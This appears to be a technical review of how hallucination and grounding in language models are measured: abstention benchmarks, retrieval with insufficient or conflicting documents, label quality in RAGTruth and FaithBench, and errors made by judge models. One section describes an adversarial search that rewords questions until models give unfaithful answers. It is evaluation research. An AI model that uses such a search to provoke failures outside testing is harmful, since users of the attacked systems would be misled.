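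Reasoning usually made the Qwen models more willing to answer. Qwen3.6-27B answered 28% of the unanswerable questions with reasoning off and 57% with it on, while its wrongful refusals fell from 6% to 2%. False answers became more common in 10 of the 12 models, but in Qwen3.5-9B they fell from 32% to 17%. Results from one model family can't establish a general rule, but *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which covers 20 datasets, also concluded that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions.

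Every model sometimes answered correctly without the evidence, presumably from memory, and larger models in most families did this more often. A failure to abstain can therefore come from guessing or from knowledge the model was told not to use.

Zhang and colleagues also trained several small models on the task. More training on answerable questions led to more false answers, and more training on unanswerable ones led to more wrongful refusals. When they trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on both versions of each question, however, its false answers to questions that require combining several facts fell from 57% to 18%, while its wrongful refusals rose only from 7% to 11%.

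The pairing was important. In another run, the answerable examples came from datasets of multi-fact questions and the unanswerable ones from a dataset of simpler questions. The model then answered 63% of the unanswerable multi-fact questions and declined 62% of the answerable simple ones. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking whether the passage contained the answer.

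### Search results that fall short

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search can return passages on the right subject that don't contain the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated these cases from those in which the model had enough information and still made an error. They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

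People labelled 115 questions and their passages by this definition. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of their labels, so Joren and colleagues used it to label three larger sets of questions. In one of these, Musique, where each question requires two to four linked facts, the context was insufficient for 55.4% of questions.

For the 52 cases that people had labelled insufficient, the models responded as follows:

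| Model | Wrong answers | Cases declined | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 32 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | 38 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 | 29 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 28 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 | 26 | 5 |

With so few cases, small differences between models may be due to chance. The ranking also depends on whether correct answers count as successes. Joren and colleagues count them as successes because they want a model to combine the passages with its own knowledge. If the user has told the model to rely only on the passages, those answers are failures too. GPT-4o then fails in 20 cases instead of 8, and Gemini 1.5 Flash has the fewest failures, with 14.

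On the three larger sets, models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when the context was insufficient. They also answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of these questions had only two possible answers, so a guess had a good chance of being right. For others, the model had learned the missing fact in training.

The models generally declined to answer less often when given retrieved passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate of declining fell from 100% without passages to 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of context alone may make a model more confident. But much of the drop must be appropriate, since many of the passages contained the answer.

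Newer systems still differ widely in how they handle weak search results. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares three commercial services that answer questions from a customer's documents. In 54 trials with weak search results, the Gemini service answered 53 times, OpenAI's 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times. The paper describes answering and declining in such cases as opposite policies, so a test of a finished product measures its developer's choices as well as the model's ability. A citation also doesn't guarantee that the source supports the answer. Outside the trials designed to expose gaps in the documents, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources.

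Retrieving more text makes the context more likely to contain the answer, but it can also increase fabrication. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports tests of 35 open-weight models with contexts of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. Fabrication rose steeply with context length, and at 200,000 tokens every model's fabrication rate was at least 10%.

Benchmarks can also wrongly label an answer as missing. Some rely on a list of passages that people marked as relevant, and treat the answer as absent if the search returns none of them. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) examines this practice on MTRAG, a set of conversations about documents. The rate of "false misses", where the answer was present despite the label, rose from 23% to between 38% and 40% with better search methods. For one method, 56 of the 109 false misses involved only passages that the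 annotators had never seen for that question. A benchmark with such labels would count a grounded answer as a failure to abstain, and would do so more often as search improved.

### Contradictory and false documents

Ming and colleagues also tested models on documents that contradict each other. They took 1,500 passages and joined each to an altered copy that supported a different answer. In one example, the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker in one document and William Shakespeare in the other. Models had to reply "conflict" if the documents disagreed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 94% of cases and GPT-4o in 93%, but the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in only 14% and Phi-3-medium in 4%.

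A model that answers "Richard Parker" fails to report that the documents disagree, but it has not made an unsupported claim in the usual sense, because one document supports the answer. A judge that only looked for a supporting sentence might pass the answer, and the user would not know that the sources conflict.

The instruction to look for conflicts lowered accuracy on ordinary passages, which a test using only contradictory documents would not have shown. When Ming and colleagues added the instruction to questions about ordinary passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

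The remaining *FaithEval* task uses documents that contradict common knowledge. Ming and colleagues took about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from school science and had a language model write a passage supporting a wrong option for each. One question is why a tree branch floats on water, and its passage supports the answer that wood is magnetic. That is the expected answer, because the instructions are to use only the passage. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly with no passage, but gave the expected answer only 47.5% of the time with the false passages. People reached 95% on a sample, so the passages were clear enough.

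These errors mainly indicate that models rely on memory. *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of hallucination tests that includes this one, likewise reports that models often revert to common knowledge when a document contradicts it. This matters more clearly when a company's leave policy differs from the usual one and an employee needs the policy in the document. When a science passage is false, the most useful response might be to report its claim and warn that it is wrong, but a multiple-choice question leaves little room for that.

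Developers still use parts of *FaithEval*. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model for legal and other uses, includes the unanswerable and inconsistent tasks but not the counterfactual one. Evidence on how newer models handle false documents is mixed. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, turned the multiple-choice science questions into open questions and tested five commercial models on 100 of them. The share of faithful answers ranged from 72% for GPT-5-mini to 92% for GPT-5-chat. All five models scored well above GPT-4o's 47.5%, but the changed format and the use of a judge model make a direct comparison unsafe.

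Zhang and colleagues used a different set of false documents and found that models did much worse on altered passages than on accurate ones. Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning off, gave the expected answer to 88% of questions about accurate passages and 47% of questions about altered ones. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 85% and 42%. Both models declined about 13% of the questions about altered passages, so most of their failures were wrong answers. At least some recent open-weight models still have trouble following a document that contradicts what they learned in training.

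### Rewording the question

The main experiment by Sharma and colleagues left the documents unchanged and varied only the wording of the question. They tested the five commercial models and five small open-weight ones on 100 examples from each of three datasets: general knowledge, financial documents and the false science passages. For the commercial models, the procedure was roughly as follows:

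1. The model answers the original question, and a judge model checks the answer against the document.
2. Another model proposes a new wording of the question.
3. A judge checks that the two wordings mean the same thing, in the sense that each implies the other.
4. The model answers the new wording, and a judge scores the answer.
5. The search uses these scores to look for wordings that produce worse answers.

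An attack succeeds if the model answers the original wording faithfully but not an equivalent rewording. Success rates for the commercial models ranged from 10% to 51% on the general and financial questions, and from 35% to 70% on the false science passages. The model had already answered the same question faithfully from the same document, so these failures indicate sensitivity to wording.

The success rates do not measure how often an ordinary rephrasing would cause an error. The search tries many wordings to find one that causes an error, so a small risk per attempt adds up. If each wording had an independent 5% chance of causing an error, ten attempts would produce at least one error about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

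In the attacks on commercial models, only 11% to 20% of failures involved unsupported or fabricated content. About 23% involved refusing, hedging or claiming there was too little information, and 29% to 36% involved a faulty inference from the evidence. Refusals were more common in the attacks on open-weight models, partly because several of the search methods looked for wordings that made the reply "Unable to answer" more likely.

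The rewordings also may not all have kept the original meaning. Two people checked 150 examples, and Sharma and colleagues measured their agreement with the judge on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.80 and 0.86 on whether an answer was faithful, but only 0.68 and 0.64 on whether two questions were equivalent. Some successful attacks may therefore have changed the question slightly, in which case a different answer would not be an error.

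Larger models were not consistently harder to attack, even though the larger Llama models answered the original questions more accurately. Sharma and colleagues describe the models they tested as smaller, non-reasoning models, and leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

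## Errors labelled by people in RAGTruth and FaithBench

Researchers measure how often a judge model is right by comparing its verdicts with labels from people who have read the same documents and responses. Two collections of such labels are RAGTruth, which Cheng Niu and colleagues published in 2024, and FaithBench, from 2025. Researchers who later rechecked RAGTruth found that its labellers had missed many errors, so a judge's score also depends on how carefully the labellers read.

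### The RAGTruth collection

RAGTruth contains responses from six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The models did three tasks:

- Summarisation: the model summarises an article.
- Question answering: the model answers a question from passages supplied with it.
- Data-to-text: the model writes an overview of a business from a structured record in data published by Yelp, the review site.

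In each response, human labellers marked the spans (stretches of text) that the source did not support. A response with no marked spans counts as grounded. If the labellers overlook the only error in a response and a judge correctly flags that response, the flag counts as a false alarm.

### Errors the labellers missed

Blue Guardrails' public dataset *ragtruth-plus-plus*, usually called RAGTruth++, contains new labels for 408 of RAGTruth's summaries and answers. Miriam Kümmel described it on the Blue Guardrails blog in 2025. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that two annotators reviewed each response independently and that the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. If the new labels are right, the original ones covered at most a tenth of the unsupported spans. The average rose from about one span in every five responses to about two per response. Some responses may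 still have no errors, because a single response can contain many spans.

Yu and colleagues also themselves re-labelled a larger set of 2,675 responses from all three tasks. A language model first checked every response and flagged the 1,546 (about 58%) where its judgement differed from the original labels. Two of the researchers then reviewed each flagged response independently and discussed any disagreements. They found at least one error in each of 676 responses that originally had none marked.

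The new labels identify 1.68 times as many faulty responses and 3.1 times as many faulty spans as the original labels. If the reviewers cleared none of the responses that the original labellers had marked, the 676 additions imply that the share of faulty responses rose from about 37% to about 62%. If they cleared some, both shares are lower.

Yu and colleagues sorted most of the 3,540 spans they added into four kinds:

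| Kind of error | Share of added spans | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 38.6% | The document calls Turkey the easiest place from which to enter Syria. The response calls it a common route. |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 25.4% | An illness affected 100 people, of whom 95 were passengers and 5 were crew. The response gives 100 passengers and 5 crew. |
| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% | The document says a fraternity suing for defamation would have to establish damages. The response says it cannot demonstrate financial harm. |
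| Interference from prior knowledge | 8.1% | The document names a plaintiff as Joe Doe. The response calls him John Doe. |

The passenger count is wrong on any reading, so a labeller who accepted it made a mistake. The Turkey example is less clear, because the easiest way into a country is often a common one, and some careful readers would accept the paraphrase. Generalisations are the largest group, so part of the increase probably comes from stricter reading rather than closer attention.

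Yu and colleagues' method could also have left errors unmarked. The 1,129 responses that the language model did not flag kept their original labels, and the researchers checked only 70 of these. They found more than 98% to be correct, so at most one was wrong, but a sample of 70 can't rule out an error rate of several percent. If both the original labellers and the model missed an error, it would usually have stayed in the data as correct text.

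Yu and colleagues' own detector gives some evidence of this. It uses GPT-4o mini to split a response into claims and check each one against the document. Under the researchers' labels, it caught 89% of the faulty answers and 83% of the faulty summaries. Under the RAGTruth++ labels, which cover a subset of the same two tasks, it caught 72% of the faulty responses. The subset may be harder or its labellers stricter, but one would also expect this drop if two people reading every response found errors that language models tend to miss.

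Incomplete labels can affect both the training and the testing of judges. According to Tamber and colleagues, Vectara trained HHEM-2.1-Open partly on RAGTruth's training set. Both re-labelling projects covered only the evaluation set, so the number of errors missing from the training labels is unknown. If the training labels miss errors at a similar rate, HHEM learned from many examples in which unsupported text was unlabelled.

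The missed errors also weaken the assumption that raters will notice a mistake when they have the document. RAGTruth's labellers had it and were looking specifically for unsupported text. OpenAI's contractors ranked several outputs at a time, so they probably paid less attention to details such as a wrong passenger count.

### How FaithBench selected its summaries

FaithBench has 750 summaries, ten for each of 75 passages. Bao and colleagues took the passages and summaries from Vectara's original leaderboard and selected them as follows:

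1. They chose ten models from eight families, mostly the smallest current version in each family, and grouped the ten summaries of each passage.
2. They looked at the verdicts of five detectors on each summary. The detectors were HHEM-2.1-Open, Google's True-NLI and TrueTeacher, and two prompted judges, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. A summary counted as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it.
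3. They ranked the passages by their number of challenging summaries and kept the top 115, each of which had at least seven.
4. They removed passages that contradicted themselves, contained stray advertisements or image captions, or required knowledge of European sports terms that the annotators lacked.

FaithBench focuses on summaries that detectors disagree about, to save the annotators' time for difficult cases, since software can already find the obvious errors. This makes its error rates a poor guide to how models perform on ordinary documents. Suppose that a model writes 1,000 summaries. Detectors correctly agree that 900 are sound and 20 are faulty. They disagree about the other 80, half of which are faulty. The model's true error rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%, but the error rate in a benchmark made only of the disputed summaries would be 50%.

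The passages are also unusual. Some came from datasets that researchers built to trick models, for example by joining facts about two unrelated people. One passage says that "Hourglass" is a song by the electronic duo Disclosure and also the title of James Taylor's fourteenth album. GPT-4o's summary said Disclosure's song was on Taylor's album, a mistake that few news articles would lead to.

FaithBench's annotators found unwanted hallucinations, the most serious kind, in 40% of GPT-4o's summaries and 73% of Qwen2.5-7B's, the lowest and highest rates among the ten models. Bao and colleagues warn that the results hold only for challenging samples. Estimating how often the models make such errors in general would require knowing how many summaries the selection left out and how many of those were faulty.

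Comparisons between models are more reliable because all ten summarised the same passages, but 75 summaries per model is still a small sample. GPT-4o had 30 summaries with an unwanted hallucination and GPT-3.5 Turbo had 33, a difference too small to establish that either is better.

In FaithBench, some models had higher rates of unwanted hallucination on shorter passages, whereas Vectara later found that rates rise with article length. In a sample of the FaithBench errors on shorter passages, Bao and colleagues found that models often added information that was missing from the passage and hard to verify elsewhere. Few of the passages have more than 400 words, however, so FaithBench can't test what happens in long documents. Models may well add information to very short texts and also lose details in very long ones.

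### Labels for borderline claims

FaithBench's annotators could give an unsupported span one of three main labels. One of these, "unwanted", covers contradictions and additions that are not factual. In an example from the instructions, the passage gives the weight of goldfish as 1 pound and that of koi as up to 2 pounds. A summary that gives koi a weight of 1 pound is labelled "unwanted" because it uses the goldfish's weight.

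"Benign" is the label for acceptable additions like "the Portuguese capital". Similarly, few readers would object if a passage gave the price of "Tesla's Model S" and the summary added that Tesla makes the car. "Questionable" is for cases on which people may disagree, such as changing a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours". Summaries with no marked spans are "consistent".

The rankings change depending on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 48% and tied for third place when only unwanted hallucinations counted. When benign and questionable ones also counted, its rate rose to 83% and it fell to seventh. Benign was the most serious label in about a fifth of its summaries.

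Eleven people labelled the summaries. Most specialised in detecting hallucinations, and half had published research on the subject. At least two annotators read each summary, and a tool highlighted sentences in the passage that were close in meaning to the span they selected. To measure agreement, Bao and colleagues used each annotator's most severe label for a summary, ranking unwanted as the worst, then questionable, then benign.

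They used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance:

| Categories compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent; unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent; benign; unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign; questionable; unwanted | 0.582 |

Annotators agreed fairly well on the clear cases and less well when borderline labels were included. Agreement was lowest with the "questionable" category, as expected for a label that marks cases where people may disagree.

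Discussion also raised these figures. The annotators worked alone in a first round, then met to resolve their differences, though they could keep any label they felt confident in. In the first round, alpha was sometimes as low as 0, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task, in which even experienced professionals miss errors. The alpha of 0.749 therefore measures agreement among specialists after they have discussed their labels, and is poor evidence that one person reading a summary alone would find the same errors.

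### Giving a judge earlier labels

Tamber and colleagues used FaithBench to build a judge called FaithJudge. It relies on the fact that people have already found errors in several responses to the same document. The procedure for a new summary is roughly this:

1. Choose an article for which FaithBench has labelled summaries, and have the new model summarise it.
2. Give the judge model the article together with the earlier summaries. For each marked span, include its label and the related text in the article.
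3. Add the new summary and ask the judge whether it is consistent with the article.
4. Repeat this for the other articles and count the summaries that the judge marks as inconsistent.

If a person has marked as an error the claim that Disclosure's song is on Taylor's album, the judge receives that labelled error as an example for the "Hourglass" passage. When another model confuses the two works in different words, the judge can compare its claim with a known mistake instead of finding the error unaided.

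Tamber and colleagues tested the method by giving the judge nine of an article's ten summaries with their labels, then comparing its verdict on the tenth with the human label. They repeated this for every summary. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, on which random guessing would score 50%. This is the average of sensitivity (the share of ungrounded responses that a judge flags) and specificity (the share of grounded responses that it passes).

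OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, was the best judge without labelled examples, scoring 68.8% on FaithBench. With the examples, it scored 84.0%. As the number of examples increased, sensitivity rose noticeably and specificity fell slightly, so most of the improvement came from catching errors the judge would otherwise have missed.

The examples didn't help every judge. Qwen-2.5 7B's score rose from 57.9% with its best ordinary prompt to 71.9% with the examples, but the score of Llama-3.1 8B, a model of similar size, stayed at about 61%.

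The 84.0% figure covers only summaries that people labelled consistent or unwanted. In another test, Tamber and colleagues kept the benign and questionable summaries and counted them as errors, and they also tried the method on RAGTruth. For each response, the judge received the other models' responses to the same source with their labels. The table gives o3-mini's balanced accuracy with an ordinary prompt adapted from FACTS Grounding and with FaithJudge:

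| Responses | Ordinary prompt | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench summaries | 65.2% | 77.6% |
| RAGTruth data-to-text | 75.1% | 85.1% |
| RAGTruth summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| RAGTruth answers | 81.6% | 85.4% |

FaithJudge helped most on the two sets where the ordinary prompt did worst. On RAGTruth's summaries and answers, it gained only about four or five points. But the original labels supplied both the examples and the correct verdicts, so a judge that learned to ignore the same errors as the original labellers would score well. On these two tasks, the RAGTruth++ annotators found ten times as many spans as the original labellers. Tamber and colleagues also noticed some wrong labels in FaithBench, so a few of the judge's apparent mistakes there may be correct verdicts.

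The method is also limited to documents with responses that people have already labelled. A company can't apply it to its own contracts without paying for labels on several summaries of each one. The labelled responses come from older models, so if a new model makes a kind of mistake that none of them made, the examples don't directly help the judge detect it.

### Results by task

Tamber and colleagues then used FaithJudge to evaluate newer models on 72 FaithBench articles and on sources from the three RAGTruth tasks. These are the shares of responses that the judge marked as faulty for four of the models:

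| Model | FaithBench summaries (72) | RAGTruth summaries (150) | RAGTruth answers (139) | RAGTruth data-to-text (150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 9.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.9% | 14.7% | 9.4% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.4% | 12.7% | 12.2% | 51.3% |

An experimental release of Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 18 faulty summaries out of 72 on FaithBench and 1 faulty answer out of 139 in question answering. Summaries may contain more claims than answers, but the two sets also differ in how researchers chose the documents and how thoroughly people labelled them.

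The two summary columns use the same task and judge, but all four models' rates were about 2.6 to 4 times as high on FaithBench as on RAGTruth. Much of this gap probably comes from FaithBench's selection of disputed passages, though its more detailed labels may also make the judge stricter.

The models differ most on data-to-text tasks. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate was four percentage points higher than GPT-4o's on FaithBench summaries, but 31 points higher when the models wrote about businesses from structured records. FaithBench results are therefore a poor guide to how much these two models differ when they generate text from a database.

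Gemini gave one faulty answer in 139 items, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4%, even if every verdict is correct. That answer may not have contained an unsupported claim, because FaithJudge also counts invalid responses, such as a failure to do the task, as hallucinations.

The RAGTruth sources are not a random sample either. Tamber and colleagues removed every source for which none of the six original responses had a labelled error. This should raise the rates, because it leaves out documents that even older models handled without a marked mistake. Errors missing from the original labels probably lower the rates, because the judge's examples then include unsupported text marked as correct. Nobody has measured the two effects separately, so Gemini's rate of 0.7% could be too high or too low for ordinary questions about documents.

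## How judge errors change the measured rate

The true hallucination rate can be higher or lower than the published one, because judge models miss some ungrounded responses and wrongly flag some grounded ones. Both kinds of error are common in tests against human labels, and different judges can produce very different rates for the same set of responses.

### The accuracy of common judges

Tamber and colleagues tested judges on four collections of summaries with human labels. Besides FaithBench and the summaries in RAGTruth, they used AggreFact, which has summaries by older models, and TofuEval, which has summaries of meetings. The table gives each judge's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity):

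| Judge | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |

Bespoke-MiniCheck and Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open are specialised classifiers, and Bespoke-MiniCheck is about 60 times the size of HHEM-2.1-Open. The other two judges are general models prompted to reason step by step. GPT-4o had the highest average of any judge in the comparison, at 77.4%.

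The FaithBench scores are low partly because FaithBench used HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, among other detectors, to find difficult passages. The RAGTruth scores may be too low because some flags counted as false alarms probably mark real errors that its labellers missed.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a judge tends to miss faulty summaries or to flag consistent ones. Tamber and colleagues also report F1 scores, and the two figures together are enough to calculate sensitivity and specificity on the FaithBench test, which had 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and 203 consistent ones. By this calculation, HHEM-2.1-Open caught about 8% of the faulty summaries and passed about 97% of the consistent ones when it read each summary whole. When Llama 3.3 70B first split the summaries into separate claims for HHEM to check, HHEM caught about 60% of the faulty summaries and passed about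 73% of the consistent ones. A model that never hallucinated would therefore have a measured hallucination rate of about 3% with the first method and about 27% with the second.

Even two judges with the same balanced accuracy can produce very different rates. Suppose that judge A has a sensitivity and specificity of 77% each, while judge B has a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 95%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 77%. The table shows the rates they would report:

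| True rate | Rate from judge A | Rate from judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25.7% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 10.4% |

Most of judge A's flags are false alarms, because grounded responses far outnumber ungrounded ones. Under either judge, a model that makes twice as many errors as another looks only 2.7 percentage points worse.

A measured rate can be very low only if the judge raises few false alarms. The lowest rate on Vectara's original board was 0.6%, so HHEM wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of that model's summaries. But a low rate doesn't show how many errors the judge missed. If HHEM caught half of the faulty summaries, the true rate could have been up to 1.2%.

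### Why a perfect model would not score zero

FaithJudge, which works from earlier human labels, is more accurate than the judges above, but it still raises false alarms. Tamber and colleagues compared its verdicts with the human labels on all 750 FaithBench summaries:

| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 203 | 27 | 13% |
| Benign | 84 | 34 | 40% |
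| Questionable | 67 | 38 | 57% |
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 | 81% |

If these shares held for a new model, it would have a measured hallucination rate of about 13% even if all its summaries were consistent, or roughly 10 of the 72 FaithBench articles on the leaderboard. If its only fault were adding harmless details such as "the Portuguese capital" to every summary, the rate would be about 40%.

Among the summaries that people had labelled either consistent or unwanted, 66% were unwanted, but FaithJudge flagged only 58%. Tamber and colleagues note that it tends to underpredict hallucinations. For a better model, it would overpredict them. If 10% of a model's summaries had unwanted hallucinations and the rest were consistent, FaithJudge would flag about 20%. False alarms and missed errors cancel out only at a true rate of about 42%. FaithJudge overstates rates below that point and understates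 rates above it, so the measured gap between strong and weak models shrinks.

A judge can be too strict or too lenient with every model and still rank them correctly. FaithJudge's ranking of the ten FaithBench models differed from the human ranking on 6 of the 45 pairs. The ranking on Vectara's HHEM board differed on 16, and a random order would differ on half the pairs on average. Some of those 16 differences may come from the documents rather than judge errors, since Vectara's board covered many more documents, most of them easier.

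The judge model inside FaithJudge also matters. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses from each of three models, with these hallucination rates:

| Model under test | Judged by o3-mini | Judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judged by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.2% | 6.1% | 13.9% |
| o3-mini | 12.5% | 5.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20.5% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

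The measured rate for o3-mini is more than three times as high under the strictest judge as under the most lenient. The order of the models hardly changes. Llama 4 Maverick is always last, and the other two swap places under only one judge, where they differ by two responses.

### The FACTS judges

Jacovi and colleagues chose the judging instructions for the first version of FACTS Grounding by comparing verdicts with human labels on a private test set. They treat "accurate" as the positive class, so a "false positive" in their results is an ungrounded response that the judge accepted. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, which fit a set of 406 responses (the paper says 402), 62 of them ungrounded:

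| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught (of 62) | Grounded responses wrongly flagged (of 344) | Share of all responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 59 | 24.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34 | 39 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27 | 18 | 11.1% |

The true rate was 15.3%. Claude's figure came closest, but 39 of its 73 flags were wrong. These false alarms roughly offset the 28 ungrounded responses it missed. On a set with fewer ungrounded responses, it would have raised more false alarms and missed fewer errors, so its rate would have been too high.

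The instructions changed the measured rate even more than the choice of judge did. With a template adapted from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, GPT-4o flagged 6 of the 406 responses (1.5%), including one of the 62 ungrounded ones. With a template that included a double check, it flagged 186 (45.8%), catching 51 of the ungrounded responses but wrongly flagging 135 grounded ones. Jacovi and colleagues rejected both templates for GPT-4o, but benchmark designers who did not test their instructions could easily use one like them.

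On the leaderboard, the judges' acceptance rates differed most for the weaker models. Before the check for evasive answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 75.1% of OpenAI o1-mini's responses to the private prompts, while GPT-4o accepted 51.3%. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the gap on the same prompts was only 10 points.

The second version uses two newer judges. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 responses, of which 68 were ungrounded according to the same kind of calculation:

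| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly flagged (of 252) | Share of all responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 | 23.4% |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 | 35.9% |

Human raters labeled 21.3% of the responses ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, used as judges, each flagged more grounded responses than ungrounded ones. A judge that accepted every response would have matched the human labels 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5, but it would have caught no ungrounded responses. The FACTS researchers therefore chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to performance on grounded and ungrounded responses.

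### Correcting a published rate

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, one can estimate the true rate from the flagged rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by adding up the two sources of flags, which for ungrounded responses gives:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the errors that the judge caught and the second is its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives:

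true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are ungrounded, and a judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 70 of the ungrounded responses and 90 of the grounded ones, so the flagged rate is 16%. The formula gives (0.16 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.60, or 10%, which is the true rate.

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores from judge models. The paper also gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from estimating sensitivity and specificity with a limited number of human labels.

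The correction gives a plausible result for FaithJudge, which flagged 18 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 72 FaithBench summaries (25%). Correcting for the sensitivity and specificity measured in its test on consistent and unwanted summaries lowers the rate to about 17%, or 12 of 72. About 8 of the 18 flags would then be false alarms.

The two judges in the second version of FACTS Grounding had an average sensitivity of 58.1% and an average specificity of 78.0%. If those figures held for every model, a model with no ungrounded responses would score 78%, because the judges would wrongly fail 22% of its responses, and one with only ungrounded responses would score 42%. Every model's score should therefore fall between 42% and 78%, apart from chance variation and disqualified answers.

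Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% in the results of Cheng and colleagues, so it failed on 31.0% of the prompts. Correcting for judge errors gives a failure rate of (0.310 + 0.780 − 1) / (0.581 + 0.780 − 1), or about 25%. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, and the same correction turns its 63.8% failure rate into an impossible 116%.

The test set is too small for a precise correction. It has only 68 ungrounded responses, so the estimate of Gemini 2.5 Flash's sensitivity alone has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The correction divides by a small number, which makes such errors larger. Gemini 3 Pro's corrected rate would be about 16% if the judges' average specificity were 4 points lower than measured, and about 32% if it were 4 points higher.

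Disqualified answers also count as failures in FACTS, and the correction doesn't account for them. If o3 often failed to address the request, its failure rate would be higher even if those answers contained no unsupported claims.

Another explanation is that the judges' error rates are different for o3. If they detected all of its ungrounded responses instead of 58%, and their specificity stayed the same, its corrected rate would be about 54%. The formula works only if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the model being evaluated as for the responses used to test the judge, and there is good evidence that they often differ.

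### Error rates that depend on the responses

The FACTS tests contain some of this evidence, because Cheng and colleagues also ran the old judges on the new test set. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 27 of 62 ungrounded responses (44%) in the first set but only 10 of 68 (15%) in the second. GPT-4o's sensitivity fell from 68% to 29%. The second set may have contained subtler errors or stricter human labels. Either way, a correction based on the first set would have been badly wrong for the second.

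A study of models that turn structured data into sentences shows how the kind of error can affect sensitivity. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, compared T5-large, an older model that they trained for the task, with Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large recent model that received only a prompt and a few examples. Each model wrote text from the same 110 small sets of facts. The judges were two 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash:

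| Model under test | Faulty outputs found by people | Caught by DeepSeek | Caught by GLM | Total flagged by DeepSeek | Total flagged by GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 14 | 11 | 11 | 21 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 9 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

GLM counted seven times as many faulty outputs from T5-large as from Nemotron. Humans counted 14 from T5-large and 9 from Nemotron, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

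Most of T5-large's faulty outputs contained a corrupted name or a wrong relation between two things, and the judges caught nearly all of these. All nine of Nemotron's faulty outputs, and three of T5-large's, added something plausible that the data did not state, and the judges flagged only one of these twelve. They would therefore have favoured any model that replaced contradictions with plausible additions, even if its outputs were ungrounded just as often.

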